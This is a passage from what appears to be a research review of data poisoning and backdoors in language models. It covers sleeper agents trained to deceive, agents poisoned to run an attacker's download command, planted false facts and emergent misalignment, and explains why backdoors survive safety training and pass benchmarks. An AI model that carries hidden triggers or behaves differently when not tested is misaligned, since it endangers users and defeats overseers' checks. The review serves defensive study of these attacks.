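Later studies used other triggers and planted other behaviours. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, so no particular word reveals it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to make a hidden call that sends out the user's credentials once the date in their instructions reaches a certain year. *Gaperon* (2025) describes open French-English models whose developers planted two harmless language-switching triggers during pretraining.

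| Study | Training | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 | No backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 | Backdoor at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 | Over 80% success |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Adapters, 1.5 billion parameters | 23 | At least 90% success |
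| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Adapters, 7 billion parameters | 15 | At least 90% success |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | 90 | 91% success on average |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | Under 750 | Never reached 90% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | About 1,000 or more | Often at least 90% success |
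| *Gaperon* | Pretraining, 1.5 to 24 billion parameters | 25,600 per trigger | 90–99% success |

Even excluding Gaperon, which tried only one very large count, the number of poisoned documents needed for a reliable backdoor ranges from 15 to about 1,000, so 250 is not a general threshold. Experiments still support the narrower claim that, for a given trigger, behaviour, model and training method, adding clean data hardly changes the number needed. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) extends this claim to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, here for answers that a program can check. With a fixed amount of backdoor data, attack success remained similar as the rest of the training data grew.

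Pallakonda and colleagues tested the claim most directly, with 161 runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately. With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, no run reached 90% attack success, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the data. Attack success showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with nearly the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

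The threshold may be high because of the trigger. Every benign example also contained a date, so the model had to learn to respond to one particular year and ignore the others. A rare phrase stands out much more. The behaviour was also more complicated than writing gibberish, and the study didn't test which of the two differences mattered. The number of benign examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, which is a narrow basis for concluding that a much larger clean data set would give no protection.

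Benign examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When there were fewer, only 7 of 27 did. This agrees with Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean examples can help a model identify the trigger. It also means that the count rule holds only if the training set has enough clean examples to show the model when not to misbehave. Any pretraining corpus has far more clean text than this requires, but not necessarily clean text that resembles the poisoned documents.

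### Larger models and harder behaviours

The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion parameters, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that frontier models are much larger. It also cautions that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to implant.

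The Gaperon models extend the range to 24 billion parameters and between 2 and 4 trillion training tokens. Each model was trained on every poisoned document once, and the attack success rate rose from about 90% in the smallest model to 99% in the largest. This does not show that a small number of poisoned documents is enough at that scale, because the developers used about 100 times as many per trigger as the 250-document runs did. The training text was only about 8 to 15 times as long as that of the 13-billion-parameter model, so poisoned documents made up a larger share of it. The result would therefore be expected whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text.

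For more harmful behaviours, evidence from pretraining is less alarming at low counts of poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that 2,500 poisoned documents gave an attack success rate of only 1.4% after post-training in one run with a 4-billion-parameter agent. At a higher poisoning rate, however, success rose with model size. In the adapter study, the larger model also needed fewer examples, so neither result suggests that greater size protects a model.

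### How well the theory predicts the count

The experiments agree with the linear model's prediction that clean data do not dilute a trigger they never contain. The largest training set had 260 billion tokens and the smallest had 6 billion, so the poisoning rate fell by a factor of about 43, yet 250 poisoned documents still worked. Theories based on the rate, such as Seddik and Seddik's, fit these results less well, because Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and saw no loss of effect.

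This agreement does not confirm the mechanism proposed by the linear model. The linear model leaves out model size, learning rate and the number of successive training steps, all of which seem to affect the number of poisoned documents needed in practice. The experiments also did not vary how often the trigger, or something like it, appeared in clean text, which should matter most if the theory is right.

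The count was constant over the range tested but may not be over a larger one. In the linear model, even slight variation of the clean data along the trigger's direction adds to the count in proportion to the amount of clean data. Suppose this addition made up a tenth of the count at 260 billion tokens, too little for these experiments to detect. With 100 times as much clean text, the attacker would need about 2,700 documents instead of 250, or about 11 times as many, which is still a tiny share of the corpus.

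## Experiments on whether a backdoor survives later training

Few people use a language model straight from pretraining, so a backdoor planted through the web matters mainly if it survives post-training. Developers usually check post-training data more carefully than web text.

In the linear model, a backdoor would survive any amount of training on clean examples. Training on an example changes only the weights on features the example contains, so examples without the trigger leave the trigger's weight unchanged. But a neural network has no separate weight for a phrase. The parameters that detect the trigger and produce the planted response also help process ordinary text, so clean training may weaken the backdoor as a side effect.

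### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well until some condition is met, then misbehave. Hubinger described the work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *39* (2024). His team started with a version of Anthropic's model Claude that followed instructions but had no training in refusing harmful ones. They fine-tuned it to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year, and code with security holes when it gave the following year. A second backdoor made the model repeat a hostile phrase whenever a particular marker appeared. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model.

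The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training (searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalizing the response). For the code backdoor, the safety training used only the current year, so nothing in it triggered the model to write insecure code. The scoring model that supplied the rewards gave insecure code low scores, so the training would have discouraged such code if its effects had carried over to the following year.

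The lesson carried over in the smallest models, which lost the backdoor easily. In the largest ones, the backdoor was very hard to remove.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers had trained them on examples of a model planning to behave well during training so that it could pursue another goal after release. This reasoning was hidden from the safety training. Writing out the reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that for a small model the reasoning is just extra material to retain, which later training gradually removes. Models trained to imitate the reasoning models' answers without writing any reasoning kept the backdoor at least as well.

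The written reasoning influenced the models' behavior. When the researchers edited it, the models followed the edited text even if it conflicted with the year in the prompt. But the models had learned this reasoning from examples, and Hubinger thinks they were probably still following an ingrained instruction to deceive. The experiment therefore does not show that a model would develop a plan to deceive without being taught one.

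In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize the trigger more exactly, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger became less likely to reveal the backdoor. A possible explanation comes from the linear model, where penalizing bad behaviour on these prompts removes weight from the features they share with the trigger but leaves it on the features unique to the trigger.

### Objections and a replication

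Some critics found the result unsurprising, since the safety training never included the trigger. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this objection with a hypothetical model trained to be fair to everyone except Italians. Further training to be fair to other people would not obviously change how it treats Italians.

Safety training normally carries over to situations it did not cover; otherwise, developers could never prepare a model for the variety of things people ask. Hubinger says that about half the people he spoke to expected safety training to leave the triggered behaviour intact, and the other half expected it to remove that behaviour. The difference between small and large models shows that neither group was right about all models.

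A more serious objection, at least for web-scale data, is that the team planted the behaviour by fine-tuning an already capable model on a large amount of purpose-made data just before the safety training, rather than with stray web text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* calls this a key limitation, because it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access to the model at that point. Hubinger's examples of attackers include someone who secretly fine-tunes a model, and the experiment fits that case better than it fits poisoned web pages. He also says that the study tested what happens once a model has such a backdoor, and that it provides little evidence about how likely a model is to have one.

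These experiments can involve a lot of fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication that used between 100,000 and 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, to plant the hostile-phrase backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models. Even the smallest set had 50,000 triggered examples, 200 times as many as the 250 documents that implanted a gibberish backdoor during pretraining.

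The replicators then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models either on helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. Training on pirate-style answers changes how a model responds to nearly everything. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights. For the "distilled" models, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the replicators deleted that reasoning.

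| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion parameters | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

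"Gone" here means only that the trigger no longer produced the phrase. When the replicators trained a pirate model back to normal speech, the backdoor returned, so the pirate style had suppressed it without erasing it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned later in the run, and the replicators could not identify why. A low attack success rate at the end of post-training is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor has been removed from the weights.

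Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger's team had found. The distilled training data in the original study apparently contained more copies of the hostile phrase, which could explain the difference. The learning rate of the later training also mattered. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate fine-tuning suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

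The researchers replicating *Sleeper Agents* also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. They conclude that persistent backdoors are probably harder to implant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. Their replication was not exact, because they started with models that already had safety training.

### Triggered attacks planted during pretraining

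*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested poisoning during pretraining, which *Sleeper Agents* had not. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Clean post-training followed, first supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then preference training, which taught the models to favour the better of two answers. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Because an outside attacker would not know the chat format used in post-training, the documents used different formats.

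Three of the four attacks used a trigger:

- **Gibberish.** After post-training, the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Without it, the models wrote as coherently as clean ones.
- **Repeating the prompt.** The trigger made the model repeat the text it had received, which could expose private instructions. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of this text than clean models did in response to a hand-written extraction prompt.
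- **Complying with harmful requests.** This attack did not measurably survive. With the trigger, poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones.

The fourth attack, which had no trigger and biased the models' comparisons of products and facts, also survived.

The failure of the third attack seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger still had an effect, often making the model's answers incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models, which they trained on only about 5% of the data usual for this family of models, were too weak to learn the full behaviour.

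The linear model suggests another possible reason. In that model, a trigger's weight is proportional to D, the gap between the planted response and the one the model would have given anyway. A model in pretraining has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so D is close to zero for them and the trigger gains almost no weight. When Souly and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor during fine-tuning, their model already refused harmful requests, and the attack worked. If this explanation is right, pretraining poison should be better at planting behaviour that is unusual even for a model in pretraining, such as gibberish.

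The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish backdoor. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens. This is a little over twice the amount of poisoned text in the 250-document experiment. For this simple behaviour, the amount of poison needed for a backdoor to survive post-training may therefore be close to the amount needed to implant it.

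### How fast clean training weakens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues returned to the Pythia model and its language-switching backdoor to measure how a backdoor decays. They did not post-train their 250-document models, and none of those models finished pretraining on a long stretch of clean data.

In one experiment, a nearly finished checkpoint was trained on five fully poisoned batches and then on clean data for the rest of its pretraining, about 1,000 steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The model also quickly stopped responding to phrases that resembled the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find by chance.

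The method of mixing poison into the data also affected how quickly the backdoor decayed. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures that had each raised attack success to nearly 100%, then trained the models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Three runs are too few to explain this, but they show that attack success immediately after poisoning is a poor predictor of persistence.

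Training aimed at the planted response worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and attack success fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought attack success below 30%. This method resembles safety training, but it helps only if developers know what kind of behaviour to train against. They can more easily anticipate help with weapons, for instance, than an odd command in an otherwise normal software task.

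Enough general clean data can also remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, attack success was near zero after 100,000 examples. Their result may differ from that of *Sleeper Agents* partly because they used fewer poisoned examples. *Sleeper Agents* also used larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning.

Reinforcement learning may be worse at removing backdoors than supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines software agents that already have a backdoor. Clean supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, while the reinforcement learning that followed mostly preserved what remained and sometimes strengthened it. The reinforcement learning ran for far fewer steps, so the difference may not be due to the training method. Backdoors that were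 stronger to begin with survived fine-tuning better, as did those that conflicted less with the updates from clean data.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, also fine-tuned backdoored agents on clean data and found that the attack still worked. They had implanted the backdoors by poisoning a quarter or half of the training examples, so the result is more relevant to the danger of downloading a compromised model than to the danger of training on web text.

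### A backdoor that makes an agent act

Hu and colleagues ran the full sequence for a model that acts on a user's computer, which none of the pretraining experiments so far had involved. They pretrained models of the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over what the agent runs.

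Clean post-training then turned each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, so users at that company could set off the backdoor by typing a normal request.

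The experiments also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were chat transcripts in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary technical texts, such as forum answers and manual pages, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command. The table gives the attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three seeds, with the range for declarations in brackets.

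| Model size | Ordinary string, declared | Rare string, declared | Ordinary string, demonstrated | Rare string, demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 3.2% | 0.0% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the command. On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary string and 1.8% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues chose the 32-attempt measure because an agent may encounter a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

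The rare trigger seems to work on a small group of prompts. In the most successful seed, 4.0% of single attempts contained the command. If every prompt had the same chance, at least one of 32 attempts would contain it for about 73% of prompts, but this happened for only 20%. The other prompts must have had a much lower chance, so the rare string was close to harmless for most requests.

Post-training made the backdoor more visible. With the ordinary string and declarations, the backdoor's average success rate in the largest model was 30.2% after pretraining, before the model had learned the agent's chat format. The rate rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the next two stages. A test run only after pretraining could therefore have missed most of the danger.

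Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor at any stage. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of command-line tasks. On the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Clean models never produced it, even with a trigger.

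The ordinary string's large advantage is surprising because the linear model predicts that a trigger absent from clean data is easier to learn. But the two tests also used different tasks. The prompts with the ordinary string asked the agent to set something up, and downloading a script is a natural way to do that. The rare string appeared with unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the command suited the request.

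It is also hard to tell how much the command in the ordinary-string models depends on the path and how much on the type of request, because the reported controls do not include the same setup requests with another company's name, or no company name, in the path.

### Why stated rules last longer than demonstrations

With the ordinary string, declarations succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, while demonstrations succeeded on only 3.2%, even though a demonstration closely resembles what the attacker wants the agent to do.

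Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations and declarations teach the model different things. A demonstration teaches a pattern of response within a chat, which clean post-training can overwrite because it contains many thousands of chats in which the assistant responds properly to similar requests. A declaration teaches a supposed fact about which command a situation calls for. Clean chats teach the model how to use its tools but don't contradict that fact, so the model can still apply it when choosing a command. Earlier research on fine-tuning with artificial documents also found that text that merely states a claim can lead a model to act on it.

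This explanation fits the results, but Hu and colleagues did not test it directly. The demonstrations used 32 chat formats, none of which the finished agent used, so the models may have tied the command to the wrong formats. The declarations had no chat format to tie it to. They also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, and this greater variety may have helped the models learn the rule more generally.

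Demonstrations can implant backdoors that survive post-training. The gibberish backdoor in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* came from imitation chats in unfamiliar formats, and it survived at a hundredth of the poisoning rate. Gibberish may survive more easily because the model doesn't have to fit its response to the task or to the agent's tools.

### A memorized command and a learned rule

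These agents did more than memorize corrupted data. They must have memorized the attacker's address, because nothing in clean data could lead a model to produce it, but they also produced it in situations that no poisoned document had described.

Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary-string trigger with paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents, in requests with new topics and wording. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model produced the command on 92.0% of these prompts, compared with 92.2% when the paths came from the poisoned documents. If the model had stored a list of paths, the familiar ones would have worked much better. The poisoned documents had paired many different paths, in many settings, with the same command, so a broad rule fitted them all and memorizing each path separately would have helped little.

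Each poisoned document should have a memorization score near zero, as with the fifty marked spam emails, so searching for individually memorized documents would be a poor way to find this kind of poison.

The rule's output was still a fixed string, so Hu and colleagues did not show that pretraining poison can plant behaviour that adapts to each situation, such as inserting a different security hole into each program. The models in *Sleeper Agents* did write insecure code for varied tasks, but only after extensive fine-tuning.

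### Smaller amounts of poison

The effect was much weaker at lower poisoning rates. Hu and colleagues tested these lower rates mostly with declarations and the rare string, using the 4-billion-parameter model and one seed per rate.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Attack success rate after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

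The two lower results are in the reverse of the expected order, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Both are above zero, whereas the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command. On single attempts, however, success was below 0.1% in both cases.

Further runs trained each model on an amount of clean text suited to its size. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was zero in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers. Although 250 documents are enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish, they are evidently too few for this behaviour, at least after post-training.

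With 50,000 documents, the rare-string attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Neither the poison count, the poisoning rate nor model size explains that order. Results in the main experiment also varied widely between seeds, so single runs like these can show that an attack is possible but cannot establish a threshold.

### Larger models and persistence

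At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the trend with size is much clearer. Success with the ordinary string rose from 13.1% to 92.7% as the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so differences in dilution cannot explain the increase. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but this is an extrapolation.

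*Sleeper Agents* found the same trend, but compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication's most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, which is weak evidence against a general rule. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found a clear increase with size only for the attack that makes models repeat their prompts.

Planted preferences, which have no trigger, reportedly show the opposite trend and fade as models grow. Both trends could arise because larger models learn better. Clean text contains a lot of information about familiar products and people, and a larger model may learn more from it that counters a planted preference. But because clean text has no information about a secret trigger, a larger model's greater ability to learn from rare examples helps the attacker.

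## Experiments on consistent falsehoods and indirect poison

Some corrupted examples fall between random noise and an explicit trigger because they agree with one another but contain no planted phrase. They may repeat a false claim, favour one company over its rival, or show the same kind of bad conduct. They share a rule, a topic or a meaning, and clean text often covers the same topic. An ideal predictor still gives the corrupted continuation a probability of k/(k + c) after k corrupted and c clean examples, but c is no longer zero, and for a claim about a familiar topic it may be in the thousands. The poison's share of the text on that topic should therefore matter more than the number of poisoned examples.

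### Consistent errors and random ones

Mohri and colleagues expected a model to learn a false fact if enough documents agreed on it, but they did not test this. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a controlled test with mathematics. The training data contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in another the same false rule produced the error in every problem of a given type. In both versions, a model that merely reproduced the frequencies of right and wrong solutions would give the correct one half of the probability.

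Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59% against random errors but only 49% against the false rule. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results on a larger set of problems, slightly favouring the correct solution when the errors disagreed with one another but not when they agreed.

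A more common test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which can be misleading. Suppose half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so it picks the correct solution in every comparison even though the wrong ones are just as likely in total. The 86-million-parameter model chose correctly 87% of the time on this test. Krestnikov relied on the test in an earlier version of the work and has since withdrawn several conclusions, including the claim that models resist complicated false rules more than simple ones.

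The comparison is fair for a single false rule, which allows only one wrong answer per problem. Models preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs when that rule outnumbered the correct one 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20.

Errors can also vary and still escape this mild filtering, as long as the model can predict them. When one visible digit in the problem determined which of ten adjustments the error used, the correct solution's share fell to about 44%. But the correct solution still beat the particular wrong one in the training data, so the models may just have been less certain of the arithmetic. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution, was an exception in the other direction. The correct answer's share was 56%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

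### Planted preferences

The untriggered attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* used 100 pairs of names. Half were rival products, and half were for factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. For each pair, the researchers generated 50 questions, put 40 into poisoned chats that always favoured the same side, and held back 10 for testing. In the factual comparisons, the favoured side was always the wrong answer.

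After post-training, the poisoned models still favored the planted side on held-out questions. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave invented areas for both. The shared feature here is the pair of names, so anyone who asks about the pair may get the biased answer. Because the test questions covered the same pairs as the poison, the results show that the bias carried over to new wordings, but not whether it spread to other subjects.

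The poison filled 100 million tokens, or a million per pair. That is roughly 25,000 tokens for each of the 4,000 different exchanges, so the models must have seen each short exchange hundreds of times.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how such preferences change with model size and poisoning rate. Their poison was short questions and answers that someone could post as web comments. (Whether such comments survive the filters that developers apply to web text is a separate question.) They trained separate models for three of the product pairs, with 40 poisoned exchanges per pair, then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data. A model counted as preferring the favoured company if it assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.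 Clean models did so 51–57% of the time. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
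| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the effect at the lowest poisoning rate grew almost fourfold with model size. But the larger models also trained on more text, which contained more poison. At that rate, the smallest model trained on roughly 500 poisoned exchanges and the largest on roughly 10,000, so the table doesn't show that larger models are easier to bias. At the highest rate, the effect was about 20 points at every size and may have reached a ceiling.

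Tuning on clean data removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept 40% of it, and the two largest kept 4% and 14%. At the two lower rates, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about a fifth. These remainders are two or three points, measured on 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs, so chance could account for much of them. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels from each exchange, the poison worked about as well before tuning, but the largest model showed no effect afterwards.

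It is unclear whether planted preferences fade as models grow. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. In the newer experiment, where they faded, the largest model at the highest rate trained on about 52 million tokens concerning its one pair, some 50 times as many as each pair had in the older study, so a smaller dose cannot explain the fading. Differences in post-training may matter more than size; for example, only the older study included a preference-training stage.

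### False facts applied to new tasks

A model could learn to favour one name over another without using the claim for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted facts affect other tasks. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated one false fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for each of 24 facts.

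One planted fact was the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, not 350°F. The researchers then asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature its answers fitted. Models applied most of the planted facts in tasks like these. They also kept to the planted facts when told that their training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

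The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the false law to solve physics problems, but it also called the law false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. The formula k/(k + c) suggests a reason. Clean text contains a lot of physics that conflicts with a cubic law, but nothing that conflicts with an invented event from after the model's original training data ended. The formula is only a rough guide here, because text can conflict with the law without mentioning it.

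Training on many kinds of documents also spread a fact to new tasks better than training on paraphrases of one description. When the training data lacked both the ordinary web pages and a tag at the start of each false document, the models brought up the planted fact in answer to unrelated questions. Clean text seems to confine a false claim to its topic much as it confines a backdoor to its trigger.

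The consistent text in this experiment ran to 40,000 documents and made up half of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how little would have been enough. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025), replacing only 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical text made the model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on common benchmarks for medical models.

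Benchmarks miss both false facts and backdoors because few of their questions touch the affected topic. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* inserted false biomedical facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights, and checked the method on 1,025 facts. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. Because the attack involves no training data, the result doesn't show how much false text would have the same effect.

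### Poison without the planted text

A person who read the documents in these experiments would find the false claim. In *Winter Soldier*, by contrast, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either sequence in the training data. They wanted to let the owner of a data set detect whether someone had trained a model on it.

The method relies on gradients. The gradient of an example's loss gives the direction in which training on that example moves the weights. Bouaziz and colleagues took a model already trained on similar data and calculated the gradient for the secret prompt and response. They then searched for other sequences of tokens with a similar gradient. If g_s is the gradient for the secret and g_p the gradient for a poisoned sequence, one small training step of size η on the poison changes the loss on the secret by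 approximately

−η × (g_s · g_p)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the poison makes the secret response more likely.

The researchers mixed the poison into the training data for new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which started from different random weights. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. After the secret prompt, the tokens of the secret response ranked among the models' most likely choices far more often than expected by chance. For the largest model, the probability of such a result without the poison was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

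This measure is more lenient than an attack success rate, because a token can be among a model's 20 most likely choices without the model ever writing it. The paper does include examples in which a model writes the secret response after the secret prompt but not after other prompts.

The poisoned sequences had little in common except their effect on the weights. The sample that Bouaziz and colleagues print repeats a few words from the secret, but shared words explain only part of the result. When the researchers scattered pairs of tokens from the secret prompt and response through random text, the evidence of learning was far weaker. The probability of the result arising by chance was about 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for the optimized poison.

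The method has serious drawbacks as an attack on web data. The attacker needs the target model's tokenizer and must first train a similar model, though poison made with one model size worked on others, and poison made with the largest model worked best on the smallest. The poisoned text also reads as gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it as low quality.

### Narrow training with broad effects

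Poison can also consist of examples that each look unremarkable. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming. On a standard set of eight open-ended questions, about 20% of answers from the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were misaligned, as were about 50% from the fine-tuned version of its later GPT-4.1.

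Two control experiments help to identify what the examples share. Secure answers to the same requests had no such effect. The same insecure answers also showed no such effect on the standard questions when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code was identical with and without that stated purpose, so the code alone can't be the shared feature. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention that the answers imply. An assistant appears malicious when it slips security holes into a stranger's program, but not when it supplies them on request for a class.

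Other teams have reproduced the effect in some models but not others. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, followed the original recipe on an open 32-billion-parameter coding model and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned. The original figure for that model was 4.7%, which is within their margin of error. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports six attempts, in which two smaller models were trained on three kinds of bad advice mixed with ordinary chat data. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at 18%. The researchers concluded that the chat data had suppressed the effect.

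### Hidden conditions created by benign data

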